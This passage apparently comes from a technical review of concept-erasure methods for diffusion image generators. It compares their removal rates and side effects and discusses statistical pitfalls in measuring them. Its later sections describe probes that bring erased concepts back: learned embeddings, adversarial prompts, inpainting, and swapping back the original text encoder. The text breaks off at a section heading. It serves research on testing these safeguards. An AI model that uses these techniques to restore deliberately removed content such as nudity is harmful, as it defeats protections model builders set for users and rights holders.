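In the earlier two-dimensional example, $C$ had 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere, the key was $(1, 0)$ and the desired output was zero, so $d^Tk_* = \tfrac23$. With the same numbers, minimizing UCE's objective would move the output 40 percent of the way to zero, from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.6, 0)$. Multiplying the erasure term by a weight $w$ changes this fraction to $wd^Tc/(1 + wd^Tc)$, which is 87 percent for $w = 10$ and approaches 100 percent as $w$ grows. Changing $w$ doesn't change the direction of the edit.

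The two methods also get $C$ from different sources. The GAN editor estimates it from the keys that occur when the model generates random images, so it reflects everything the model ordinarily draws. UCE computes it from a hand-written list of concepts. A concept missing from the list is protected only by the general term $\lambda I$ and by any resemblance to listed concepts. When Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased ten artists, they had to preserve about 500 others before the styles of artists they had neither erased nor preserved stopped changing noticeably.

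Without a list, as in the object experiments, $C_0$ is $\lambda I$ and $d$ points along $c$. The edit then cannot separate what is specific to churches from what the word's embedding shares with other buildings. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* uses a direction of the form $C^{-1}c$ to avoid this problem, but applies it to cross-attention values during generation, without changing any weights.

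When an edit covers several names, the rank of $\Delta$ is at most the number of names. Erasing 50 artists can therefore change each matrix's response along up to 50 input directions.

### What the edit leaves alone

The formula shows how far an edit extends to other wordings. For another embedding $c'$, the output changes by

$$\Delta c' = (v_* - W_0c)\,\frac{d^Tc'}{1 + d^Tc}.$$

The edit affects "an old church" to the extent that the phrase's embedding lies along $d$. A synonym such as "cathedral" may have a smaller component in that direction. A description of a steeple, pews and stained glass may have almost none, in which case the matrices would pass on nearly the same information as before.

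UCE changes what a concept's name retrieves by editing $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the cross-attention layers. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, these matrices contain about 19 million parameters in total (Novello and Tonello, 2026, *Empty SPACE*). UCE leaves the other 98 percent of the U-Net unchanged, including the layers that help to draw an object even when the prompt doesn't name it.

ESD-x has the same limitation, although it changes more weights within cross-attention. ESD-u changes the drawing layers, but its loss trains them to avoid the concept when they receive its name, not to become unable to draw it. Tests that get around the name are therefore a natural way to check all three methods.

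Name-based editing is a poor fit for watermarks because they appear in images whose prompts don't mention them, so there may be no word whose meaning the editor can usefully change. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists watermarks among the implicit concepts for which its closed-form method needs further work. ESD-u looks like a better candidate because it changes layers that contribute to every image. One could test this by erasing the word "watermark" with ESD-u and counting watermarks in images made from ordinary captions.

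### Other methods that researchers test for traces

Experiments on traces also cover several methods that change more of the network or repeat the edit.

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It adjusts the weights to increase the model's error when it predicts the noise in pictures of the concept.
- The task-vector method first fine-tunes the U-Net to draw the concept more strongly, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. It resembles the extrapolation that Tiwary and colleagues tried on GANs.
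- RECE repeats UCE. After each edit it calculates embeddings that still bring the concept back, and then edits the model's response to those as well.
- STEREO begins with a search for prompts that recover the concept, and uses the strongest of them in a single round of fine-tuning.
- MACE trains a small low-rank adapter for each concept and merges the adapters into the model with a closed-form calculation. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes it as able to erase up to 100 concepts at once, but computationally expensive.

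### Closed-form editing in 2026

Recent methods keep UCE's speed and are designed to remove its side effects or to work on larger models. The table compares three new methods with UCE on removing objects. Each figure is the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the object.

| Test | Method | Target | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, Stable Diffusion 1.4 (Zhang and colleagues) | Original | 85.9 | 85.9 |
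| | UCE | 7.8 | 79.2 |
| | Double projections | 0.8 | 83.5 |
| Ten classes, FLUX (Zhang and colleagues) | Original | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| | UCE | 23.9 | 88.4 |
| | Double projections | 1.0 | 90.0 |
| Five classes, Stable Diffusion 1.4 (Sun and colleagues) | Original | 98.1 | 98.7 |
| | UCE | 14.0 | 98.5 |
| | Orthogonal edit | 4.6 | 98.7 |
| UnlearnCanvas benchmark (Lee and colleagues) | UCE | 5.7 | 39.4 |
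| | Text-encoder edit (HiRM-S) | 3.8 | 97.8 |

UCE's results vary widely between tests. It preserved other objects almost perfectly in one test but mostly failed to preserve them in another. Results differ even on the ten classes used in the original experiment. UCE left golf balls recognisable in 56 percent of images in one 2026 test, compared with 0.8 percent in the original paper. The tests used different classifiers, prompts and sets of objects, so each new method is best compared with UCE within the same test.

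Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, start from a weakness of the UCE objective, which encourages preserved outputs to stay close to their old values but doesn't require them to stay the same. A preserved concept $p$ changes $|d^Tp|/d^Tc$ times as much as the target, so concepts similar to the target change most.

Their solution turns preservation into a hard constraint: $\Delta c_j = 0$ for every concept on the list. Let $P$ be the matrix that removes from a vector everything lying in the directions spanned by the preserved embeddings. The smallest update that also sends $c$ exactly to its anchor is

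$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - W_0c)\,(Pc)^T}{c^TPc}.$$

This is the GAN formula with $Pc$ in place of $C^{-1}c$. The edit uses only the part of the concept's embedding that no combination of preserved concepts can reproduce. The other projection in the method's name determines the anchor, which is the closest match to $c$ that a set of safe concepts can produce, rather than a single word. This generally makes the edit smaller.

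With the hard constraint, the update becomes large if the target closely resembles a combination of preserved concepts, because $Pc$ is then very short and the update is divided by $c^TPc$. A large update could change concepts outside the list a lot. Zhang and colleagues can limit this by ignoring the least important directions in the preserved list, but preservation is then no longer exact.

Preservation wasn't perfect in practice either, with the score for other objects dropping from 85.9 to 83.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues explain that the vectors reaching the layer also depend on a word's position and the rest of the prompt, so they differ from the vectors on the list. On FLUX, a newer model with a different architecture, they avoided this problem by editing an embedding layer instead, and other objects lost only 0.6 points. Churches remained the hardest class to erase, recognisable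 in 12 percent of images after double projections and 63 percent after UCE.

Sun and colleagues do not use addition. They first experimented on the matrices that process the prompt, using the concept "cat". Halving all the weights barely changed the images, but slightly rotating the whole layer's output changed what the images showed. Rotating parts of the layer independently spoiled the images. They concluded that direction encodes a concept's meaning and that the angles between directions matter for image quality.

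Their edit therefore replaces $W_0$ with $QW_0$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles. In the basic version, $Q$ minimises UCE's two error terms, and a singular value decomposition gives the solution directly. To protect ordinary content, they include the average of $cc^T$ over the words in 30,000 image captions, as the GAN edit did with average statistics over random images. To edit many concepts at once, they compare the spaces spanned by the targets and anchors instead of matching each target with its anchor.

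After the orthogonal edit erased 100 celebrities, a face detector recognised the erased celebrities in 3.4 percent of images and other celebrities in 94.4 percent, compared with 58.7 and 76.8 percent for UCE. The orthogonal edit took 4.3 seconds.

But an orthogonal matrix discards no information. The edited outputs for "dog" and its anchor are exactly as far apart as the original outputs were, and multiplying the edited outputs by $Q^T$ restores all the originals. The rank-one update can send two different names to the same output, whereas this edit does so only if their original outputs already matched. The edit's low target rates are good evidence that the name no longer produces the object, but the edited layer still separates the concept from its anchor as well as before.

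Concepts can also be harder to erase from larger models. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) has 340 million parameters in the matrices that UCE edits, 18 times as many as version 1.5. When Novello and Tonello erased Van Gogh from SDXL with UCE, CLIP still assigned 86 percent of the images to Van Gogh, down from 100 percent. Strengthening UCE's erasure term didn't help, so the soft constraint is probably not the main problem. Novello and Tonello suggest that the model spreads information about a concept across many redundant weights.

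SPACE adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which drives most of them to zero. No single formula solves this objective, so SPACE repeats a short calculation about 1,000 times, which takes under two minutes and leaves 80 to 90 percent of the edited weights at zero. For Van Gogh, CLIP accuracy fell to 72 percent, still far from removal. The side effects were larger than UCE's: accuracy fell from 100 to 58 percent for Picasso and from 98 to 74 percent for Warhol, while UCE kept them at 98 and 96 percent. The damage to Picasso isn't surprising, since zeroing most of a matrix is a much broader change than a rank-one update. SPACE did better on nudity, cutting the number of nude images from 61 to 16, compared with 37 for UCE.

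Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, edit the text encoder instead, before the name even reaches the denoiser. Earlier experiments had traced many visual attributes to the encoder's first block of layers, but changing that block's output directly also damaged other concepts. Their method, HiRM, trains only the first block while measuring the result at the last, where the encoder has combined the words into a complete meaning. For each token $t$ of a prompt naming the concept, it minimises

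$$\|h_t - a\,s_t\|^2,$$

where $h_t$ is the last block's output, $s_t$ is a replacement direction and $a$ is a scaling constant. One version, HiRM-R, uses random directions. The other, HiRM-S, uses the output for a broader category, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh", and is the version in the table.

Because the edit doesn't change the denoiser, an editor can use the edited text encoder in other models that have the same original encoder. Lee and colleagues put an encoder trained to avoid nudity into FLUX with no further training. On three sets of prompts designed to elicit nudity, the nudity rate fell from 87–88 percent to 38–44 percent, and the CLIP score on ordinary captions stayed at 0.308. FLUX also uses a second text encoder, T5, which the edit doesn't change. This may be why so much nudity remained.

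The edit is easy to undo because it changes only the CLIP text encoder and leaves the denoiser unchanged. The original encoder is publicly available, so a user with the weights can swap it back in and recover everything the edit removed.

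## Counting the feature in new images and measuring side effects

A target rate means little unless we know which images the experimenters generated and how they looked for the feature, as the conflicting results for golf balls after UCE showed.

### Comparing paired images

A sound test generates images from the same inputs with both the original and the edited model. For a GAN, these inputs are the latent codes. For a diffusion model, they are the prompts and the seeds that determine the starting noise, and the sampler, number of steps and guidance strength must also stay the same. A classifier, a segmentation network or a person then checks each image for the feature. A person should see the images in random order without knowing which model made them.

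The feature can then appear in both images of a pair, in neither, only in the original model's image, or only in the edited model's. The last outcome is easy to overlook in the overall count, where an edit that removes ten watermarks and adds three to previously clean images appears as a drop of seven.

Paired images also show changes to the rest of the scene. In example pairs from *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, the target concept disappears, but other details change too. With unpaired images, these changes would look like ordinary random variation.

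### What a small count can show

The $3/N$ limit on the true rate after a count of zero follows from a short calculation. If the true target rate is $p$, the chance that $N$ independent images all lack the feature is $(1-p)^N$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a count of zero, at 95 percent confidence, solves

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

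The comparison between the rank-one edit of the church generator and zeroing units uses a similar calculation. If the two edits are equally good, each remaining watermark is equally likely to come from either model. The chance that all six bottom marks come from the same model is $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or about 3 percent. For four marks, the chance is $2 \times (1/2)^4$, or about 12 percent.

If one model produces no marked images, the other must produce at least six for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If zeroing 60 units leaves marks in 0.4 percent of images and the rank-one edit leaves none, an experimenter would need about 2,000 images from each model to have an 80 percent chance of finding at least six marked images.

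Tests of diffusion models often use fewer images per concept. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) uses 100, so a concept that appears in 3 percent of outputs could still be counted zero times. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used 150 images for each of ten classes, combining five wordings with 30 seeds. The target class appeared in 96.1 percent of images from the original model, 26.5 percent after ESD, 18.5 percent after UCE and 15.0 percent after Receler, a method that trains against adversarial prompts.

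The gap between UCE and Receler would be statistically significant if all 1,500 images were independent. But images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If there are $m$ images per prompt and the results for two of them have correlation $\rho$, the effective sample size is roughly

$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With $m = 30$ and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,500 images give about as much information as 220 independent ones, and the gap could be due to chance. Adding prompts therefore helps more than adding seeds.

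### Testing inputs that used to produce the feature

Most random latent codes are of little use for testing watermark removal, because the original model produces no watermark from them either. It put marks along the bottom of only 26 images in 1,000. If the edited model produces none in a similar sample, only about 26 of those images tested the removal. By the formula above, as many as 11 percent of the bottom marks could survive the edit.

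A more efficient test uses only codes from which the original model drew a bottom mark. Collecting 1,000 of them would take about 38,000 images from the original model, but a program can do most of the searching, and the same codes can be reused to test every later edit. If the edited model produces no marks from those 1,000 codes, at most 0.3 percent of the old marks remain, or about 8 marks per 100,000 random images. Reaching the same conclusion with random codes would require inspecting about 38,000 of the edited model's images.

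This test cannot find marks that the edit creates in new places. If $q$ is the original target rate, $s$ the share of old marks that survive and $n$ the rate of new marks in previously clean images, the edited model's overall rate is

$$qs + (1-q)n.$$

The selected codes measure $s$, and a random sample of previously clean codes is still necessary to measure $n$.

Selecting inputs also avoids counting the original model's failures as successful removals. For *EMMA*, a benchmark covering 206 concepts, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw celebrities from short descriptions that left out their names. The unedited model drew the right person in only 4 percent of images, so an edit that did nothing would score 96 percent for removal. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only combinations of prompt and seed for which the original model draws the concept.

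### Errors in the detector

Suppose a detector flags a share $h$ of the images that contain the feature and a share $a$ of those that don't. If the true rate is $p$, the measured rate is

$$r = hp + a(1-p).$$

If a watermark detector has a detection rate of $h = 0.9$ and a false alarm rate of $a = 0.01$, an edit that reduces the true watermark rate from 2.6 to 0.1 percent lowers the measured rate $r$ from 3.3 to 1.1 percent. The edit removed 96 percent of the watermarks but appears to have removed only two thirds, because nearly all the images flagged afterward are false alarms. A person can remove these false alarms by checking every flagged image. If $h$ and $a$ are known, the true rate can also be estimated as $(r-a)/(h-a)$.

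Watermarks that the detector misses make an edit look more effective than it is. If a detector finds only half of all watermarks, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about $6/N$ instead of $3/N$. The bias is worse if the detector misses more after the edit, perhaps because the remaining marks are fainter. If half the watermarks survive but the detector's hit rate falls from 90 to 30 percent, the measured reduction is 83 percent instead of 50 percent.

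There is some evidence that detectors get worse on edited models' images. Wei and colleagues labelled the objects in generated images by hand and compared their labels with those of three detectors. The researchers scored agreement from 0 to 1 by dividing the number of labels found in both sets by the number found in at least one.

| Detector | Original model's images | Edited models' images, average |
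|---|---|---|
| ML-Decoder, an object classifier | 0.970 | 0.678 |
| CLIP | 0.965 | 0.507 |
| ShareGPT4V, which writes captions | 1.000 | 0.368 |

The edits may not have caused the whole drop. The original model's images came from prompts that named the object, while the edited models' images also came from indirect descriptions, which may produce more complicated scenes. The score also covers every labelled object, so it doesn't show how often the detector misses the target. Still, a detector's accuracy on the original model's images is clearly a poor guide to its accuracy after an edit.

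The detector should also be independent of the edit. When Moon and colleagues removed glasses from a face generator, they used the same classifier to sort the images for making the edit and to count the glasses afterwards. If the classifier tended to miss a certain kind of glasses, it could have put images of them among the examples without glasses, then missed them again in the final count. The risk is greater when training directly lowers a detector's score, because the generator can learn to produce images that score low while still containing the feature. Bau and colleagues avoided this dependence in their edits to domes and smiles by using a person's brush marks to make the edit and separately trained networks to measure the result.

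The results also depend on how a study decides that an object is present. Zhang and colleagues merged near-duplicate labels such as "cassette player" and "tape player", which raised the original model's measured accuracy. They also counted an object as present only if it was the classifier's first choice, while some earlier studies accepted any of the top five. They describe their rule as stricter, which is true for concepts that should survive. But it is more lenient for the erased concept, because an image in which that concept ranks second counts as a successful removal.

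A detector can make the opposite mistake and flag an image that contains only a fragment of the target. Shi and colleagues found that some flagged images had only the target's texture or some of its parts. Whether such an image counts as a failure depends on what the editor wanted to remove, so experimenters should decide this before counting.

### Measuring what else changed

An edit that turned every image into noise would have a target rate of zero. A test of SAeUron, which suppresses a concept's features during generation, had a similar result. The method removed the target from every image, but the average CLIP score fell from 25.75 to 14.07, which means the images no longer matched their prompts well.

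For paired images, LPIPS outside the edited region measures unintended changes directly, but it doesn't measure the quality of whatever replaced the target. When Bau and colleagues turned church domes into spires, LPIPS outside the domes was only 0.02, but in 1,000 comparisons, crowd workers found the original model's image more realistic 63.8 percent of the time. Some of the new spires probably looked wrong, and LPIPS missed them because it was measured only outside the edited region. For the smile edit, workers preferred the original 50.9 percent of the time, about what chance would give. LPIPS also counts harmless changes, such as one plausible cloud replacing another.

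The mask also depends on a detector, and the same network that identified domes for the mask counted how many had changed. If the network missed a dome that the edit replaced with a spire, the change would count as damage instead of success.

FID can improve even as a model loses abilities. In EMMA's tests of object removal, FID relative to real photographs fell from 42.85 for the original model to 34.81 after ESD and 34.64 after UCE, although both edited models were worse at drawing objects similar to the target. The generated images included some from prompts for the erased objects, so FID may have fallen because the replacements happened to resemble the photographs more closely.

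*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* instead measures FID and LPIPS against the original model's images, which shows how much the edit changed the output, whether for better or worse. It measures erased concepts, retained concepts and ordinary captions separately, so that the intended removal doesn't count as damage.

Average scores on ordinary captions can miss severe damage to a few concepts. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a model that can no longer draw cameras after an edit aimed at guns. Few captions mention cameras, so the average would barely change. In one test, STEREO reduced the average CLIP score only from 25.75 to 24.74. But in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026), it scored 18 out of 100 for preserving close neighbours of the erased concept, such as donkeys after an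 edit aimed at horses.

People can notice faults that automatic measures miss, but what they notice depends on what they are asked. If they judge only realism, they will accept a convincing picture of the wrong church. They would find the change if they compared the images from before and after the edit and listed the differences, but this takes longer and usually means checking fewer images.

Edits can also change who appears when the prompt doesn't specify. Wei and colleagues compared images of "a person" with images of "a man" and "a woman" from the same model. The original model's neutral images were slightly closer to its images of men, by 0.005 on a CLIP similarity scale. After ESD erased a concept, the gap was between 0.007 and 0.014, depending on the kind of concept. But when measured with SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure, the gap barely changed after erasing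 objects, at 0.050 compared with 0.051. Wei and colleagues also conclude that ESD increased ethnic bias, but their CLIP scores don't support this, since the gaps between White and other groups mostly shrank.

### Descriptions that avoid the name

A prompt can ask for a dog without using the word, for instance by describing "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". EMMA includes five short and five long descriptions of each concept that ChatGPT wrote. Four native English speakers checked a sample by choosing the described concept from five options. They were right 91 percent of the time for short descriptions and 93 percent for long ones, and always right for objects.

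The table gives EMMA's results for 79 everyday objects, with 30 images per prompt. The first four columns of figures show how often the erased object appeared. The last two show how often the model drew other objects correctly, either random ones or those most similar to the erased object.

| Model | Name | Synonym | Short description | Long description | Random objects | Similar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
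| Original | 94.3% | 59.1% | 70.7% | 76.8% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 17.9% | 32.4% | 38.3% | 87.8% | 74.6% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 19.9% | 22.0% | 26.2% | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 9.5% | 23.6% | 29.5% | 91.6% | 79.4% |

MACE almost eliminated objects when the prompt named them, but long descriptions still produced them in 29.5 percent of images, which is 38 percent of the original model's rate. With descriptions, ESD still produced the objects at 50 percent of the original rate, and UCE at 34 percent. These edits therefore weakened the response to descriptions considerably, but much less than the response to the name. UCE's relatively high rate for named objects may be partly due to its anchors. The experimenters redirected "cat" to "animal", and a model prompted for an animal will sometimes draw a cat.

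More specific names can also get around an edit. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, erased broad categories such as "vehicle" and then prompted for members such as "car" or "red car". After erasure by six different methods, 92 to 95 percent of the images still contained vehicles, compared with 96 percent for the original model. We would expect this from an edit that changes the response to one word. It is a failure only if the editor meant "vehicle" to include cars, as most people probably would.

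### Damage to similar concepts

In EMMA, every edit in the table did more damage to objects similar to the removed one than to random objects. The difference was largest for ESD, where scores fell by 20 percentage points on similar objects and 7 on random ones. The damage to art styles was greater. The original model recognisably imitated similar artists in 68.7 percent of images, and this fell to 20.0 percent after ESD, 30.2 percent after UCE and 58.1 percent after MACE.

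Concepts can also be linked because people mention them together. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) erased one concept from familiar pairs such as "sun and moon" and tested the other. Accuracy on the other concept fell from 88.5 to 57.5 percent after erasure with Receler, but only to 86.1 percent with UCE.

Erasing an object can also make the model more likely to give that object's attributes to other things in the prompt. Saha and colleagues used prompts such as "a wooden bench and a bird". After an edit meant to erase benches, the bird sometimes came out wooden. The original model transferred the attribute to the wrong object in 35 percent of images, while the edited models did so in 52 to 61 percent.

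The measured damage varies between benchmarks. Saha and colleagues found that a model edited with UCE drew concepts it should have kept in about 67 percent of images. EMMA's figures for UCE were 93 percent for random objects and 86 percent for similar ones. The original model scored between 92 and 95 percent in both benchmarks. One possible reason for the difference is that Saha and colleagues also erased combinations such as "blue couch", after which the models could no longer draw a blue chair. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides software that tests 12 removal methods on the same nine measures, which should make such disagreements easier to trace.

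Wang and colleagues argue that some damage to similar concepts is unavoidable. They recorded a layer's activations for many prompts and estimated how much of the region occupied by the target concept's activations lies close to those of neighbouring concepts. The overlap was 0.89 for dogs, whose neighbours include puppies and labradors, and 0.27 for castles. If similar activations produce similar images, an edit that suppresses the target throughout its region must also disturb the neighbours that share it. They derive a lower bound on this disturbance that is proportional to the overlap.

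Their experiments partly fit this argument. STEREO's preservation score was 1.8 out of 100 for the neighbours of dogs and 32.0 for those of castles. But 32 is low for a concept with so little overlap, which suggests that the method itself probably causes much of the damage to castles' neighbours. None of the 13 methods they tested combined strong removal with good preservation of neighbours. STEREO let the target reappear under indirect prompts only 3.5 percent of the time. SEOT, which changes the text embedding during generation, scored 85.1 for preserving neighbours but let the target reappear 24.5 percent of the time.

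## Testing for traces through prompts, latents, partial images and added noise

An edited model that rarely produces the unwanted feature from ordinary inputs may still produce it from others. Researchers test for this by optimising prompts or latent codes, giving the model part of an image to complete, or adding noise during generation. If the feature appears, that alone doesn't show that the weights kept any knowledge of it, because the input may have supplied some of the information needed to produce it.

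### Searching a GAN's latent codes

Moon and colleagues searched for bangs in a Progressive GAN after removing that feature from it. They started from 10,000 random latent codes and repeatedly moved each code a little in the direction that raised a classifier's score for bangs, within a limit on the total change. They ran the same search on the original model. This search can produce an image that scores highly without showing bangs, so they trained a second classifier from a different random start and used it to count the images with bangs.

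| | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Images with bangs, random codes | 3.54% | 0.96% |
| Images with bangs, after the search | 14.28% | 5.54% |
| FID, random codes | 23.54 | 24.00 |
| FID, after the search | 44.25 | 38.39 |

After the search, the edited model drew bangs more often than the original model does from random codes, so the edit did not make bangs unreachable. But the search also increased the original model's rate, to four times its earlier level. The edited model's rate was 27 percent of the original's before the search and 39 percent after it, so the edit still suppressed bangs considerably.

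The search was also weak. Even in the original model, which can certainly draw bangs, it produced them from only one code in seven. If a search this weak finds nothing in an edited model, that is poor evidence that the feature is unreachable.

It is unclear how much of the 5.54 percent reflects a trace. Moon and colleagues had trained a reference model without bangs for a similar generator, but they ran the search only on the original and edited models. If the search had also raised a reference model's rate to about 5 percent, the edited model would show no more trace than a model that never learned bangs. The search might then be assembling bangs from a general ability to draw hair, or fooling both classifiers. The classifiers had the same design, so they probably share some errors, and the rise in FID shows that the images had become much less natural. People could test whether the classifiers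 were fooled by checking a sample of the images that the second one counted as having bangs.

### Seven edits under the same probes

Lu and colleagues ran probes on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after seven different edits. The 13 target concepts were ten objects, including churches, golf balls and parachutes, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the target. The last row shows the same measure for concepts the edit should not have affected.

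| Test | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | RECE | Task vector | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Learned embedding | 71.2 | 65.9 | 31.8 | 58.2 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Adversarial prompt | 26.8 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 7.2 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Image begun by the original, 5 of 50 steps | 42.7 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 36.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
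| Image begun by the original, 10 of 50 steps | 62.1 | 54.8 | 36.9 | 45.4 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
| Added noise, best of 24 images | 21.9 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Unrelated concepts | 75.0 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 71.7 | 60.4 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

All seven edits look successful and perform similarly when tested with plain prompts, but the probes show large differences between them. The three edits that resisted the learned embedding, namely task vectors, STEREO and gradient ascent, also did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

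### Learned embeddings

A prompt reaches the denoiser as a sequence of vectors, so an experimenter can look for a vector that works like the object's name but belongs to no real word. The technique is called textual inversion. It starts from example pictures of the target, freezes the model's weights, and adjusts a vector $e$ until the model predicts the noise in those pictures as accurately as possible:

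$$e^* = \arg\min_e\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, [c, e])\|^2.$$

Here $[c, e]$ is an ordinary prompt $c$ with the new vector $e$ inserted. The experimenter then generates images from prompts that use $e^*$ in place of the name.

For UCE, this raised the target's accuracy from 4.4 to 71.2 percent, close to the original model's 78 percent in the same experiments. The large gap between the two ESD variants makes sense, because ESD-x changes only how the prompt influences the image, while ESD-u changes the layers that generate it.

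A result like this doesn't prove that the edited model kept the concept, though many researchers treat it as proof. *PROBE* (2026), which applies a similar search to text-to-video models, argues that because all the model's parameters stay frozen, anything the search recovers must come from information already in them. The parameters do stay frozen, but the search also learns the vector from pictures of the target, so what it recovers could come partly from the vector.

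People normally use textual inversion to make a model draw something it has no word for, such as a particular toy. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) used learned embeddings to bring back erased concepts before Lu and colleagues did, and describes the technique as "injecting" a concept into the model's vocabulary. In *SuMa* (2025), embeddings from early in the search produced little or nothing of the target, those from the middle captured its general meaning, and later ones came much closer. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from the embedding.

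That improvement has two possible explanations. The vector may act as an increasingly accurate address for a church that the network can still draw. Or it may act as a description that combines a stone building, a spire and pointed windows, all of which the network needs for other pictures. A vector of 768 numbers is much too small to store a set of photographs, so the network must supply most of the detail in both cases. But under the second explanation, general knowledge of buildings would be enough.

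Weng and colleagues learned embeddings for ten everyday classes in three ways: on the edited model, on the original model, and on the original model after adding slight noise to the example pictures. They then used each embedding in the edited model. The table shows how often an object detector found the target.

| Edit | Named in the prompt | Learned on the edited model | Learned on the original | Learned on the original from noisy pictures |
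|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5% | 91.1% | 41.2% | 74.0% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 90.4% | 35.7% | 54.2% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 56.0% | 12.4% | 15.1% |

An embedding fitted to the original model brings the target back much less often than one fitted to the edited model. It probably lies closer to the vectors for the object's real name, whose effect the edit has changed. Weng and colleagues think that noisy pictures shift the embedding's meaning, which would move it away from the part of the input space that the edit covers. Using noisy pictures works well against ESD and UCE, even though the search never used the edited model. So these two edits cover only a limited region around the name, which agrees with what the UCE formula implies about synonyms and descriptions.

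The averages hide large differences between objects. After erasure with Receler, embeddings learned on the edited model brought back dogs in 92 percent of images but birds in only 18 percent. How thorough a method appears therefore depends on the object tested.

A failed search can also have more than one explanation. With gradient ascent, accuracy on the target stayed at 0.6 percent, perhaps because the model can no longer draw it. But accuracy on unrelated concepts was only 52.2 percent, compared with 75.0 percent for UCE, and any embedding may be harder to learn in a damaged model. An experimenter could check by learning embeddings for objects the edit didn't target. If the search recovers a bicycle but not a church, the failure is specific to churches.

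### Adversarial prompts

An adversarial prompt is a sequence of real tokens that a program chooses to make the model produce the target. Because the program picks from a fixed vocabulary, the prompt can hold much less information than the freely adjustable vector used in textual inversion. Success with an adversarial prompt is therefore better evidence of a trace than success with textual inversion, although the tokens can still describe an object without naming it.

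In Lu and colleagues' experiments, these adversarial prompts recovered less than learned embeddings for five of the seven edits. The choice of search can greatly affect the result. RECE's target rate was 7.2 percent with adversarial prompts, about the same as gradient ascent's, but 58.2 percent with learned embeddings. RECE had blocked a series of embeddings that it calculated, but textual inversion evidently found others.

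Gradient ascent and task vectors showed the reverse, with higher rates for adversarial prompts than for learned embeddings. The prompt search works on each test prompt separately and uses a classifier to guide it, whereas textual inversion looks for one vector that suits all the example pictures. The prompt search can therefore find more, even though a search over all vectors should in principle be at least as powerful as a search over words in the same position.

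The searches also differ in how much computation they use. In a comparison by Shi and colleagues, the adversarial prompt search took about 400 passes through the network per test to compute gradients. A learned embedding took more than an hour to train for each combination of concept and edit, but each test after that took only one ordinary generation. Results for two edits are comparable only if both edits were tested with the same amount of searching.

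### Filling in a hidden region

Inpainting is the task of filling in a missing part of a picture. Lu and colleagues covered a square in the middle of an image of the target object and had each edited model fill in the square. They reasoned that a model that retained no information about the object should fail to restore the missing part.

The classifier recognised the target in 77.7 percent of the original model's completed images and in 61.7 to 69.1 percent of the edited models' images. Even gradient ascent, which had resisted every other probe fairly well, scored 61.7 percent. But these figures tell us almost nothing about traces, because the classifier looked at the whole image. The hidden square was 225 pixels wide in an image 512 pixels wide, so it covered

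$$\frac{225^2}{512^2} \approx 19\%$$

of the area. The other 81 percent still showed the object that the original model had drawn. A classifier can recognise a garbage truck with a blank square on its side. Lu and colleagues could have measured this by filling the square with plain grey and running the classifier again. If the accuracy had been about 60 percent, the edited models would have added very little.

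The CLIP scores are more useful because Lu and colleagues computed them only inside the hidden square. The original model scored 29.5.

| UCE | ESD-x | RECE | Task vector | Gradient ascent | ESD-u | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26.9 | 26.8 | 26.3 | 25.9 | 24.8 | 23.9 | 22.7 |

The methods rank differently here than on the other probes. Task vectors almost completely resisted learned embeddings but scored only slightly below UCE on this test, and in one example the model restored a recognisable piece of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. ESD-u was far more vulnerable to embeddings, yet it restored less of the target in the square. STEREO and gradient ascent filled the square with little that was meaningful.

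However, the model can continue the colours, textures and edges in the visible part of the picture. A model that has learned to extend swirling blue brushstrokes could fill a hole in *Starry Night* without knowing the painting. The probe would be more informative if the mask covered whatever distinguishes the target from similar things, such as the steeple of a church that otherwise looks like a town hall. If the edited model restored the steeple, it would have added something that the visible part did not contain, though the prompt could still have helped.

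### Finishing an image that the original model began

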